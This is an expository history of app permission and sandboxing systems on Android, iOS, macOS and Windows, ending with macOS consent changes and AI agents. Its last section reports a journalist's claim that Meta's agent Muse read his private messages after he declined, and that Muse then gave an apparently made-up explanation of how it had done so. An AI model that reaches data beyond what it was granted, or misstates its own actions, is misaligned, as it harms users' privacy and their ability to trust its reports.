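Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 Android users in the United States for six weeks for *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017). The users accepted 84 percent of permission requests. They refused calendar requests least often, at 10 percent, and microphone requests most often, at 23 percent. Right after accepting requests, they were uncomfortable with about 10 percent of their decisions. At the end of the study, the researchers described data that apps on the participants' phones could already reach, without telling them that the apps had this access. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29 percent of these cases.

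A much larger study found almost the same overall refusal rate. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (2021), Cao, Xia and colleagues recruited people in ten countries and territories through online advertisements. From November 2019 to May 2020, 1,719 of them kept a monitoring app on their own phones for 30 days. They made 36,152 permission decisions and refused 16.7 percent of requests.

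| Permission | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Microphone | 30% |
| Calendar | 25% |
| Contacts | 19% |
| Location | 15% |
| Storage | 12% |

Average refusal rates ranged from 12 percent among participants in the United States to 33 percent in Hong Kong, where only 73 people took part. The people most worried about privacy may not have taken part, since the study required participants to install an app that monitored what they did. Another 2,207 people joined but left before the 30 days were up. The count also omits some refusals, because certain apps first show their own question and don't trigger Android's prompt if the user presses "Not now".

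Cao and colleagues found some evidence that people weren't approving requests purely out of habit. People refused 26.9 percent of requests they hadn't expected and 12.2 percent of those they had. They refused 7.1 percent of requests that the app explained and 15.4 percent of those it didn't, a difference that remained after the researchers controlled for permission type, user and app. The researchers didn't check whether the explanations were true, and a dishonest app could also use an explanation to lower refusals.

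Some people granted permissions because they felt they had little choice. For 25 percent of the approvals that the researchers asked about, people's reasons included the belief that the app wouldn't work otherwise. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), a survey and tracking study of 525 Chinese Android users, found that people with greater privacy concerns did not refuse more often, and that people with better digital skills granted more permissions. In interviews, people described prompts that interrupted them mid-task, when agreeing was the quickest way to continue.

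The refusal rate of 16.7 percent is about half the 35 percent that Wijesekera's participants would have blocked. The two studies covered requests made at different moments. A runtime prompt usually appears just after the user chooses a feature, when a request looks most reasonable. Wijesekera's screenshots included accesses in the background, long after any such choice. Google has since narrowed this gap by letting users grant more limited permissions. Android 10 let users allow location only while they were using an app, and people in Cao's study chose this for two thirds of the location requests they approved on that version. Android 11 added an option to allow location, the microphone or the camera just once.

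In the same study, users withdrew a permission they had granted earlier in only about 3 percent of decisions. Android 11 therefore began to remove permissions automatically from apps that the user hadn't opened for a few months. In December 2021 Google started to extend this to phones running Android 6.0 or later. By default it applied only to apps that targeted Android 11 or higher, but users could switch it on for many apps that targeted earlier versions. Automatic removal protects users without a prompt, and it rarely breaks anything they would notice, because an app can ask for a lost permission again when they next open it.

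Runtime permissions also do not separate an app from the libraries inside it. An advertising library, a block of code that a developer adds to an app to show advertisements, receives every permission that the app has. If the same library is in a weather app with access to location and a messenger with access to contacts, the advertising company can combine the two on its own servers. A user can answer every prompt sensibly and never learn that one company receives data from both apps. *Intra-Library Collusion* examined the apps on 30,444 phones and found that 58 percent of the phones had at least one library that could gain permissions in this way. The study assumed that users had granted every permission, and it measured only whether libraries could do this, without finding any company that did.

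### Scoped storage

Android's sandbox had another weakness that Google couldn't fix with a better permission prompt. Each app had a private folder, but photos, downloads and many apps' documents were stored in a shared area, where any app with the storage permission could read and change nearly everything. In the 2011 survey by Felt and colleagues, only 45 percent of respondents knew that this permission let an app read other apps' files, and by 2020 it was among the permissions users refused least often.

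In 2019 Google announced scoped storage, which divided Android's shared storage area. An app could save its own photos there without permission, but it needed permission to read other apps' pictures and the user's consent to change them. To open another app's document, it had to show a file picker run by Android, and it received only the file or folder the user chose. The sandboxed text editor opened files in much the same way.

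Developers who tried the early test versions of Android 10 objected that they needed more time. Google gave them an opt-out, a single line in the app's manifest that restored the old access. It also said the next version would enforce scoped storage for every app, whichever Android version the app targeted.

File managers had the most to lose, because they exist to show the user all the files on the phone, and with the picker they could see only the files the user had already found. Their developers complained that the picker was slow with large folders and turned one action into many. Other apps relied on older code that expected an ordinary file path and couldn't use the new interface. These were fair objections to the design.

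Google changed the plan in Android 11, released in September 2020. It restored ordinary file paths for photos, videos and music, and created a broad permission called "All files access", which the user must switch on in the phone's settings. Google Play allows it only for apps that need it for their main purpose, such as file managers, backup tools and antivirus programs. Apps with this permission still can't open other apps' private folders.

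Google also dropped the idea of enforcing the rule for every app at once. Android 11 ignored the opt-out only in apps that targeted API level 30, its own level. Google Play then set the deadline by requiring new apps to target level 30 from August 2021 and updates from November 2021. Developers who published there had about two and a half years from the announcement. Unlike developers in 2015, who had not known that the old permission rules were temporary, they had known from early on that the opt-out would end.

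The exception gave Google a new kind of power over other companies. In May 2025 Nextcloud, a German company whose file-sharing software competes with Google Drive, complained that Google Play had refused its Android app the broad permission. The app could still upload photos and videos but no longer any other files. Within days of the public complaint, Google offered to restore the permission. A less well-known developer might have waited much longer. No technical test can settle whether an app needs access to every file.

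### App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021, with iOS 14.5, Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the iPhone withholds the advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple also forbids other methods of tracking after a refusal, but it enforces this ban mainly through its store rules.

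People refused Apple's tracking prompts far more often than prompts for the camera or location. The analytics company Flurry reported in May 2021 that about 4 percent of users in the United States and 12 percent worldwide had allowed tracking. Companies that counted only people who had seen a prompt reported higher rates, from about a quarter to nearly half. These rates are still well below the 84 percent approval rate on Android, which suggests that people don't automatically approve every prompt. Apple's wording makes clear who benefits from tracking, and refusing it usually has no visible effect for the user, whereas refusing camera access may disable a feature.

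Apple had planned to introduce the rule in September 2020 but postponed it to give developers more time. That December, Facebook bought full-page newspaper advertisements arguing that the rule would stop small businesses from reaching customers cheaply. In February 2022 its parent company, Meta, estimated that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion.

Competition authorities have been more concerned with whether Apple follows its own rule. France fined Apple 150 million euros in March 2025, and Italy fined it about 98 million that December. Neither authority objected to protecting privacy, but both found that Apple's prompt didn't meet the legal standard for consent. Other companies therefore had to show a second prompt, so users had to agree twice but needed to refuse only once. The French authority added that Apple had not initially asked for consent in its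 own apps.

Apple replies that its apps don't track people across other companies' services, so they don't need to ask permission. Germany's competition authority questioned Apple's definition of tracking in a preliminary assessment in February 2025. Apple's rule applies when data from different companies is combined, but not when Apple combines data from its own store, devices and accounts. Apple can therefore use information from many of its own services for advertising without showing the prompt, while a small developer that shares data with one advertising partner has to show it.

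## 2011 to 2019: app sandboxes on the Mac and Windows

Apple and Google sandboxed phone apps when there was still little phone software to break. Apple began sandboxing Mac apps in 2011, and Microsoft followed with Windows 8 a year later. Both companies tied the sandbox to a new app store, but people could still install programs from outside it. Almost every app in Apple's Mac store now runs in a sandbox, but most Mac programs downloaded elsewhere still don't.

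### Containers and entitlements

In *Introducing App Sandbox* (2011), Apple's Ivan Krstić traced ambient authority on the desktop to Unix, which dates from 1971. Untrusted code was hardly a concern then, because anyone who wanted to run a program had to carry it to the computer on punch cards or tape. Krstić also ruled out more permission prompts, which he compared to a car asking the driver, just before a crash, whether to deploy the airbag.

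The Mac had included a sandbox since 2007, but its rules were written in an undocumented language, and Apple used it almost only for its own system programs. Apple couldn't just copy the iPhone's rules, because the kernel needs the rules before an app starts, and nobody can list in advance which documents a Mac user will want to open.

App Sandbox gives each app a container, a private folder for its settings and other working data. When the app looks up the user's home folder, macOS returns the container's location instead, so a lot of older code keeps working unchanged. The kernel blocks any attempt to open the real home folder directly. An app that has only its container can't use the network, the printer or the camera, or open any of the user's documents.

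For anything more, the developer adds entitlements to the app. The first version of App Sandbox had fewer than 15, such as the right to use the microphone or to make outgoing network connections. They were simple but coarse. A developer could give an app access to the whole internet or none of it, but couldn't limit it to the developer's own server. Entitlements are part of the app's signature, so a user can't remove one without invalidating the signature (The Eclectic Light Company, *sandboxes*, 2026). Users don't normally see them. Apple reviews them when a developer submits an app to the store, and may ask why the app needs each one.

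### Opening a single file

Suppose the text editor from the earlier example now runs in App Sandbox, with the entitlement to read and write files that the user selects. The shopping list and the tax return are both in the Documents folder.

When the user chooses "Open" from the menu, the editor calls the standard macOS function for showing a file dialog, as it always has. The kernel blocks the editor from seeing what is in the folder, so macOS passes the request to Powerbox, a separate program that runs outside the sandbox and can read the user's folders. Powerbox draws a dialog that looks just like the old one.

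When the user clicks the shopping list and presses "Open", Powerbox extends the editor's sandbox to include that file. The editor then opens it normally. If a malicious add-on in the editor tries to open the tax return next to the shopping list, the kernel blocks it because the user never picked that file. Dragging a file onto the editor or choosing it from the recent items menu also grants access.

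The user would have clicked the shopping list anyway, so that click can serve as the permission. This avoids an extra dialog that users might learn to approve without reading. A hostile app might try to fake the click, but Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists simulated input in these dialogs among the things a sandboxed app can't do.

At first an app lost access to the file when it quit. In early 2012 Apple added security-scoped bookmarks, which an app can store and use to reopen the same file later. Users may also grant more access than they realise. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, choosing a folder in the dialog gives the app access to nearly everything inside it, including subfolders. A user who picks their home folder for a synchronisation app gives up much of the sandbox's protection, and a bookmark can let the app keep that access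 after it quits.

A command-line tool can't show a dialog, so *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* describes a workaround in which a companion app shows the dialog and passes the access on to the tool. AI agents raise a similar difficulty. A user who asks an agent to find last year's receipts can't pick the files beforehand, and giving the agent a whole folder would expose everything in it to a prompt injection.

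### What the sandbox stopped, and what it didn't

Krstić demonstrated the sandbox with Adium, a messaging program. An attacker who took over the sandboxed version could reach files the user had sent or received since opening the program, but none of the user's other documents. To get further, the attacker would need a second flaw, probably in the kernel.

But Krstić had also given Adium entitlements for the address book and the network, so the same attacker could have copied the user's contacts to a server. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) points out that a malicious messaging app could do this without the user knowing. The sandbox can restrict an app to its entitlements but can't detect when the app misuses them.

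Researchers have also found ways around the Mac sandbox. macOS starts an app without a sandbox and switches the sandbox on early in the launch, using code that runs inside the app's own process. In 2012 a researcher disabled the sandbox by loading a library that replaced part of this code. Blochberger and colleagues later found six apps in Apple's store that claimed to be sandboxed but weren't. Their entitlement files began with an invisible text-encoding marker that macOS failed to read correctly, so it launched the apps without a sandbox. Four of the six apps looked alike and probably shared code, so the researchers suspected an accident, but any developer could have added the marker on purpose. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 10.13.5, in 2018.

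The iPhone handles the same failure more safely. Its kernel enforces the sandbox and shuts down any app that has no container.

### Three deadlines for the Mac App Store

Apple planned to require sandboxing for all Mac App Store submissions from November 2011, then moved the date to 1 March 2012. A week before that deadline, it postponed the rule again, to 1 June. MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012) quoted Apple as saying the extension would give developers time to use new entitlements in OS X 10.7.3, which had been released only three weeks earlier. Developers who had tried to meet the first two deadlines had therefore been working without features that Apple itself thought they needed.

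The final rule let developers keep submitting bug fixes for existing apps without adding the sandbox, according to Apple's notice, reproduced in iClarified's *Apple Extends Mac App Store Sandboxing Deadline to June 1st* (2012). This exemption kept old apps working, but Daniel Jalkut of Red Sweater, a small Mac software company, feared that many of them would still decline because their developers could no longer add features. He also worried that Apple's list of entitlements was too short and would permanently exclude some legitimate kinds of app.

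For many apps, conversion mostly meant finding small things that had stopped working. In *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store* (2011), Krstić gave the example of how many programs save documents. They write the new version to a temporary file, then swap it for the original, so that a crash can't destroy both. This fails in the sandbox because picking a document gives the app access to that document but not to a temporary file beside it. Apple provided a replacement function, but developers first had to discover that they needed it.

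Other apps couldn't comply because their purpose required access that the sandbox forbids. A sandboxed app can't change another app's settings, close another app, send commands to arbitrary apps, configure the network or use the accessibility functions that let one program operate another. These limits ruled out many utilities that rearrange other programs' windows or type text into them, and would also rule out an AI agent that operates the programs on the screen. Backup software needs access to every file on the disk, and Apple now directs developers of such software to Full Disk Access, a permission that the user has to turn on in the system settings.

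People who automated their work also had reason to worry. In *The App Store, sandboxing, and AppleScript*, the blogger drdrang (2011) asked how a script could open files if the user had to initiate each access. Apple still let sandboxed apps receive commands from scripts. It offered "temporary exception" entitlements to apps that had to send commands, such as a remote control for iTunes, and each entitlement named the program to be controlled. Seven years later, Blochberger and colleagues found this kind of exception in 3.2 percent of sandboxed apps. It was still the most common temporary exception in 2024, at 3.8 percent.

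### Who left, and who came back

Atlassian stopped updating the store version of Sourcetree, a tool for managing source code, before the March 2012 deadline. Atlassian wrote in *Between a rock and a hard place* that the new rules would disallow important functions the store had previously accepted, and that complying would mean removing features and making the app harder to use. It continued to offer new versions for free on its own website, and these kept the app's features and its access to users' files.

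Two well-known developers stayed in the Mac App Store longer. In 2014 Panic released version 2.5 of Coda, its program for building websites, outside the store because it couldn't solve the remaining problems with the sandbox. Bare Bones Software took its text editor BBEdit out of the store the same year.

Panic returned to the Mac App Store in November 2018 with its file-transfer program Transmit. BBEdit was back by April 2019, according to *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”*, an index on the developer Michael Tsai's blog. Apple had improved the sandbox by then, and security-scoped bookmarks were especially useful to these programs, whose users return to the same folders every day. The improvements were probably only part of the reason for either return. Apple had also redesigned the store in 2018 and opened subscriptions to all kinds of app, and BBEdit came back with a subscription. Other developers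 have left since, including the maker of PopClip in 2024.

### Gatekeeper and notarization

Apple also introduced Gatekeeper in 2012 to provide some protection against programs from outside the store. Gatekeeper checks where a program came from before the program first runs. By default, it accepts apps from the store and apps signed by developers registered with Apple.

In 2018 Apple added notarization. A developer uploads a finished app, Apple scans it for malware, and if the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket for the developer to attach to the app. macOS has required this by default since version 10.15, released in 2019 (TU Wien, *macOS Security*, 2023). macOS 13 began checking apps at every launch.

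These checks can keep known malware off a computer, and they give Apple a developer to hold responsible. They do very little to limit what an accepted program can reach. If the text editor had been notarized but not sandboxed, it would have passed every check and could still have opened the tax return. *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection* (2026) likewise treats notarization and App Sandbox as separate protections, and App Sandbox is the one that restricts access to files, hardware and the network.

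Notarization puts some limits on what an app can access, because it requires a setting called the hardened runtime. This setting blocks certain risky techniques, such as running unsigned code, and requires an app to have an entitlement before it can ask the user for access to the camera or contacts. Most developers could meet these conditions much more easily than the sandbox's, which may be why Apple was able to require notarization for nearly all Mac software.

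### Inside and outside the store

Blochberger and colleagues measured how many developers used the sandbox. From November 2017 to September 2018, they collected 8,366 free apps from the Mac App Store and 4,672 from MacUpdate, a download site that doesn't require a sandbox. They opened each app and used macOS to check whether it was sandboxed. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study in *R+R* (2024) and added open-source programs.

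| Source of the apps | Sandboxed in 2018 | Sandboxed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% | 26.1% |
| Open source | not measured | 17.8% |

Nearly all the unsandboxed store apps in the first study dated from before June 2012, so almost all new store apps complied with the rule. The improvement at MacUpdate is less certain. The second study, by employees of the Mac software company MacPaw, got usable results for only 564 MacUpdate apps, because many others wouldn't start. If the apps that wouldn't start were mostly old and abandoned, excluding them would have raised the sandboxed share even if no developer had changed anything.

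The figures for MacUpdate may also overstate the protection. Some apps run part of their work in small helper programs, each with its own rights. Of 110 MacUpdate apps with helpers, 95 had at least one helper with more rights than the app, usually because the helper had no sandbox.

In the first study, 173 apps were available from both the store and MacUpdate. The store version had a sandbox in 147 cases. In 94 of those, or nearly two thirds, the developer offered a version without one on MacUpdate.

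### AppContainer on Windows 8

Microsoft released Windows 8 in October 2012 with a new sandbox, AppContainer, and a store for apps that ran in it. Each app receives its own identifier. The app can open a file only if the file's access list includes both the user's account and either the app's identifier or a capability the app holds. Developers have to declare capabilities, which are similar to Apple's entitlements.

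If the bookkeeping program from the earlier example were a store app, it could write to its own folder but couldn't open a letter in another folder, even though the user's account could, because the letter's access list wouldn't mention the app. This limit was stricter than Vista's low integrity level, which still let a hijacked browser read such letters.

AppContainer also separates apps from one another. Before it, programs at the low integrity level could interfere with each other, according to MalwareTech's *Advanced Desktop Application Sandboxing via AppContainer* (2015). Windows programs often coordinate by creating objects with agreed names, and a hostile program can interfere by using the same name first. Scorpio Software's *Fun with AppContainers* (2019) shows that when an app in an AppContainer creates an object called "abc", Windows stores it under a path that contains the app's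 identifier, so another app's "abc" is a different object.

Apple had asked developers to put their existing apps into a sandbox and fix what broke, whereas Microsoft asked them to write new apps. Store apps on Windows 8 filled the screen, were designed for touch, and used a new set of programming functions. Sempf noted in a 2013 paper for the security conference Black Hat that these apps had a much smaller version of .NET, Microsoft's widely used programming library, because Microsoft had removed whatever the sandbox didn't allow. Mozilla's planning page for Firefox, *Windows 8 Integration*, quoted a warning that the store's rules would restrict some kinds of apps to the desktop.

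Desktop programs could also run in an AppContainer, but MalwareTech explained that they couldn't use the broker that gave store apps access to the user's documents. The developer had to add the program's identifier to the access list of every file the program needed.

The Windows Store passed 100,000 apps in July 2013, when Apple's store for the iPhone and iPad had about 900,000. That was quick growth for a store less than a year old, but the number doesn't show how many people used the apps. Windows 8 still ran old desktop programs, so most users could ignore the store.

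### Windows RT and the write-down

Users of Windows RT had no such choice. Windows RT was a version of Windows 8 for tablets with ARM processors, the kind used in phones. It came with a few of Microsoft's own desktop programs, including Office, but all other programs had to come from the store.

In July 2013 Microsoft (2013) reported a $900 million charge for "inventory adjustments" to the Surface RT, its own tablet running this system. The company had just cut the tablet's price by $150. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft stumbles in Q4 with near $1bn hit for Surface RT charge* described the charge as a clear sign that the tablet was struggling to attract consumers and couldn't compete with the iPad.

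The charge is good evidence that Microsoft had made far more tablets than it could sell at the original price, but not that buyers disliked the sandbox. The iPad also had a strict sandbox, and it sold in great numbers. The Surface RT lacked a large choice of apps, and it had the look and name of a product that could run Windows programs. Those programs were written for Intel processors, so they would have needed changes to run on it even if Microsoft had allowed them.

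### Windows 10 S and the 60 percent

Microsoft tried again in 2017 with Windows 10 S, which ran on ordinary PCs but installed programs only from the store. By then Microsoft also accepted traditional desktop programs in the store if their developers repackaged them. These programs ran outside an AppContainer, with most of the user's rights. Windows 10 S therefore restricted where programs came from more than what they could do, so it was closer to Gatekeeper than to App Sandbox.

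Users could leave Windows 10 S by switching to Windows 10 Pro. The only figures on how many did so come from internal Microsoft documents that a journalist saw in February 2018. Thurrott's *Windows 10 S is Dead, Long Live S Mode* reported that 60 percent of users had stayed, and that 60 percent of those who left did so within 24 hours. Of the people still using Windows 10 S after a week, 83 percent stayed.

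By these numbers, about 24 of every 100 buyers left on the first day, four more during the rest of the week and 12 later. Most of those who left probably found at once that they couldn't install something they wanted. Engadget's *Microsoft to drop Windows 10 S as a stand-alone product* (2018) concluded that people who bought these machines usually knew what they wanted, but those who left within a day may not have known what they were buying.

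The 60 percent figure is weak evidence that people liked the restriction. The documents, as reported, omitted the number of users and how long they had owned their computers, and the product had been on sale for only about eight months. The figure covered cheap PCs from other manufacturers but not Microsoft's own Surface Laptop, whose buyers may have behaved differently. Microsoft was also aiming Windows 10 S at schools, where an administrator may decide and many people need only a browser. Staying on Windows 10 S required no action, so the figure includes anyone who never noticed the limit.

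In March 2018, Microsoft announced that Windows 10 S would become an "S mode" of the other editions. Its public statement included no retention figures. Microsoft said it expected most customers to enjoy S mode and that anyone could leave it for free. It had earlier planned to charge some users $49 to leave, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft To Add Windows 10 S Mode to All Editions* (2018). S mode is now available only with Windows 11 Home, and a user who leaves can't return, according to Microsoft's *About Windows 11 in S mode*.

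The way out of S mode is a serious flaw in its design. Someone who needs one old program for their sewing machine has to permanently allow programs from any source. S mode had no equivalent of Apple's file dialog, which lets the user make an exception for one file and keep the rest of the protection.

### Why developers stayed out

Missing capabilities clearly kept some apps out of the sandbox, such as Sourcetree. Utilities that control other programs had no way to comply. The 94 apps with an unsandboxed second version may be further examples, if those versions had extra features. Blochberger and colleagues didn't check, and some may have been out of date. But most sandboxed apps needed few capabilities. About two thirds used the entitlement for outgoing network connections, and just under half could open and save files that the user chose. Many of the programs on MacUpdate could surely have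 worked with the same capabilities.

Apple took up to 30 percent of the price of a paid app in its store, and its reviews delayed updates, so developers had good reasons to sell elsewhere. But they could use App Sandbox outside the store without paying Apple any commission, so store fees can't be why programs sold elsewhere had no sandbox.

Developers gained little from sandboxing their apps. Customers couldn't easily tell which apps were sandboxed, because macOS showed this only in a system utility, in a column that was hidden by default. Developers could expect complaints about features that stopped working, and no extra sales. Linux and related systems show a similar pattern. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) found that fewer than 1 percent of packages on each system it studied used sandboxing functions directly, although others benefited by relying on packages that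 did.

The option to distribute programs without a sandbox mattered most, because it let developers act on all these reasons for avoiding one. Nearly every new app in the Mac App Store, where Apple required the sandbox, had one. iPhone developers couldn't opt out, because most people had no other source of apps. The Mac and ordinary Windows still allowed unsandboxed programs from outside their stores, so developers of the most demanding programs could keep distributing them that way, and users kept installing the ones they needed.

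Microsoft's experience also shows the limits of closing that route. It did so on Windows RT and Windows 10 S before the store had enough of the programs people wanted, and buyers could choose an ordinary PC instead. Microsoft did not preview a version of AppContainer for existing desktop programs until 2023. Its *Improve Win32 app security via app isolation* (2023) presented this version as a way to limit damage without "cryptic security prompts". Developers still choose whether to use it.

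## 2018 to 2026: data permissions on the Mac, from Mojave to AI agents

Most Mac programs from outside Apple's store still run without a sandbox. In September 2018, Apple began to limit them in another way with macOS 10.14 (Mojave). Other companies' programs could no longer read the user's mail, messages or browsing history unless the user had agreed. Apple calls this system Transparency, Consent and Control.

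### What the Mac asks about

The consent system can only restrict access further. If a file's ordinary permissions keep a program out, the user can't let it in through the privacy settings, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains. Apple lets apps request some kinds of access with a prompt, but users have to turn on the most powerful kinds in System Settings.

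| Setting | What it lets an app do | How users granted it before macOS 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, Photos, Camera and similar | Use one kind of data or one device | Prompt |
| Files & Folders | Open files on the Desktop, in Documents or Downloads, or on network and removable drives | Prompt for each location |
| Automation | Send commands to another app | Prompt for each app it wants to command |
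| Accessibility | Read other apps' windows, and click and type in them | Switch in System Settings |
| Full Disk Access | Read nearly all the user's data, including mail and messages | Switch in System Settings |

Some of these settings are older than Mojave, and Apple added the prompts for files and folders a year later, in macOS 10.15. Apple designed Accessibility for screen readers and other tools for disabled people, but an AI agent can use it to operate any program on the screen.

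If a malicious add-on in the unsandboxed text editor tries to open the tax return, macOS now asks whether the editor may access the Documents folder. The prompt doesn't name the add-on or the tax return, and a user who agrees gives the editor access to the whole folder. If the user instead picks a file in the standard file dialog, macOS shows no prompt, just as with a sandboxed app, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025).

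That choice can give the app access to more than one file. Tsai (2026) quoted Howard Oakley of The Eclectic Light Company as finding that the dialog lifts the app's restriction on the whole protected folder. The privacy settings don't show this change.

A command-line tool on macOS gets the privacy settings of the app that started it, usually Terminal, so people who want a tool to read protected folders normally give Terminal Full Disk Access. Every other tool they start from Terminal, including any coding agent, then gets the same access.

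### Why so many apps ask for everything

Apple says Full Disk Access exists so that backup programs can work. Many other apps came to depend on it, partly because the rest of the consent system was hard to use.

Oakley spent five months after Mojave's release looking for Apple's explanation of how macOS decides which app is responsible for a tool's request. He reported finding nothing, in a passage that Tsai quoted in February 2019, and compared Apple to a referee who changes the rules during a match without revealing the new ones. Apple did fix some early problems with software from Kensington and the games company Blizzard by updating Mojave's privacy data in November 2018, The Eclectic Light Company reported.

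macOS 10.15 added more prompts. In *Annoying Catalina Security Features*, Tsai (2019) quoted the journalist Jason Snell, who had tried a test version for 24 hours with all his usual apps and found the constant requests "incredibly annoying".

Sometimes the easiest way to stop a prompt was to give an app far more access than it had requested. In *Open message* (2023), a thread on the forum of the music notation program MuseScore, a user complained that the program requested access to other apps' data every time they opened a file, and that macOS didn't save their answer. The cause was harmless, since MuseScore was reading files of instrument sounds. But another participant suggested Full Disk Access as a temporary fix, which would also give the program access to users' mail and messages.

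Michael Tsai, who develops Mac software and writes about it, gave the developers' side in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026). All but one of his apps use Full Disk Access because important features would otherwise work badly or not at all. His spam filter, SpamSieve, needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history, and macOS gave him no way to ask for mail alone. An app also couldn't show a standard prompt for Full Disk Access or check whether it had that access. Each developer had to write instructions to guide users through System Settings.

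Tsai argued that this made deception easier. Users were used to ordinary apps asking for access to the whole disk, and they mostly read the app's explanation rather than Apple's. If an app claimed to need only the user's mail but also read their backups, the user had no way to find out.

Full Disk Access was also unreliable. Tsai (2021) quoted the developer Jerry Krinock, who had been "going through hell" trying to keep it for his apps' background programs. On some Macs, the setting failed until the user reinstalled macOS.

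Android's "All files access" permission posed a similar problem, but Google decides which apps in its store may ask for it. On the Mac, the user alone decides which apps get access, with little help in judging what an app needs.

### macOS 27 and managed Macs

Apple tightened the consent system in macOS 27 (Golden Gate), which it tested with developers in the summer of 2026. Before this release, malware with Full Disk Access could edit the database of the user's privacy choices and give itself more permissions. macOS 27 moved that database out of reach, according to an account quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The release also began to protect the data folders of selected unsandboxed apps, including Firefox.

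Some of the new restrictions worked without prompts. Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* describes how macOS now refuses certain attempts to open another developer's app data, where it used to ask the user. This spares users a question, but Apple's documentation still described a prompt, so developers could waste time looking for a mistake in their own code.

Organisations had more trouble with a change to the Accessibility permission. Some security products need this permission on employees' computers, and others use it for simpler jobs, such as recording which window is in front. Administrators could grant it on managed devices without asking the employee by installing a configuration profile, which is a file of settings. In the Apple developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer quoted documentation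 stating that Apple had deprecated this way of granting the permission in macOS 26.2 and removed it in 27.0.

As a replacement, Apple offered a combined prompt that shows the organisation's name, the app and the organisation's reason for wanting access. If the employee clicks Allow, macOS applies the organisation's default permissions, and if they click Not Now, it shows the usual separate prompts. The employee can therefore refuse a security tool that the employer considers compulsory.

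Administrators struggled to get the replacement working. One, who managed the security product Digital Guardian, reported that Jamf, which sells Mac management software, had told them Apple's new setting was not valid on any version of macOS. In another forum thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, developers said their products ran in the background without windows. The new prompt was meant to appear when a user launched an app, but users never launched these products.

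Two companies got conflicting results from the fifth test version, in August. One found that macOS accepted the old profile and displayed it as valid but ignored the part about Accessibility, so an audit would have shown the security tool as approved when it wasn't. The other started from a factory-reset Mac, where the profile worked. But if a user switched the tool's access off and on again, macOS reported to the tool that it had access while silently blocking what it tried to do.

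An Apple engineer replied that the sixth test version contained important fixes, and added, "We really want the user to be in control here." A developer then found that the old profile granted Accessibility access again, and that access returned properly after a user switched it off and on. Monitoring keyboard and mouse input across the system still caused a new prompt until the developer added another permission to the profile. Users couldn't switch off access for command-line programs, which the developer thought was a bug.

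These reports come from a handful of companies and concern unfinished software. They describe Apple withdrawing the old method before developers could get the new one to work. Microsoft had made a similar mistake when it blocked kernel patching before offering security companies replacement interfaces. Apple's later test version gave organisations back most of what they had lost, although employees could now turn it off.

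During testing, Apple had also renamed the Accessibility permission "Device Control and Data Access". In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5* (dmccluskey, 2026), an administrator asked why Apple was adding prompts so late in testing. The new name at least made the danger clearer. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a 9to5Mac article that says Apple warned in macOS 27.2 that an app with this access could send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app.

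### Muse and a journalist's messages

In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, reported that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read his private messages on his Mac without permission. Aten wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Apple's Messages app to Muse but later found the connection switched on in Muse's settings. Muse's first explanation, that it had read his notifications, was apparently made up.

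Meta denied the claim. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that users had to turn on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector before Muse could read anything. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI laboratory, said that Muse greyed out its options for reading messages until the user granted Full Disk Access, according to 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He added that the user had to confirm the grant in System Settings, after which Muse restarted, and that even a bug in Muse couldn't get around macOS's protection. Aten maintained that Full Disk Access had been off when Muse read his messages.

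Two developers tested whether this was possible. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added code to his own unsandboxed Mac app to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to have his app read the database through Terminal, which might already have Full Disk Access. macOS then prompted him for permission to let his app control Terminal, and Reece thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

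Jeff Johnson, another Mac developer, tried to reproduce the events by installing Muse on a virtual Mac and recording the screen as Muse ran for the first time. Muse could open the Full Disk Access page in System Settings, but only the user could turn on the switch. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded Aten's messages, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, unless Muse had exploited an unknown flaw in macOS.

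A later article by Aten seemed to suggest that he had turned the setting on and then off again, although Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found his account confusing. If he did, Muse might have copied the messages while it had access, or macOS might have failed to withdraw the access. In Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple*, a user who had upgraded to macOS 14 described apps that could still read the Mail folder after losing Full Disk Access. Apple examined that report and found no security issue.

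Johnson's explanation is the most likely, although neither test could establish what had happened on Aten's computer. That explanation still reflects badly on the consent system, because a technology journalist probably gave an agent access to nearly everything on his Mac and either forgot or didn't understand what he had done.

Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, suggested that such misunderstandings might be common because people assume a Mac works like an iPhone. An iPhone user can agree to everything Muse asks for, and Muse still can't read their email or encrypted messages, because Apple offers no permission that would let another company's app read them. People who expect the same on a Mac may click OK to every request and think they are still protected.

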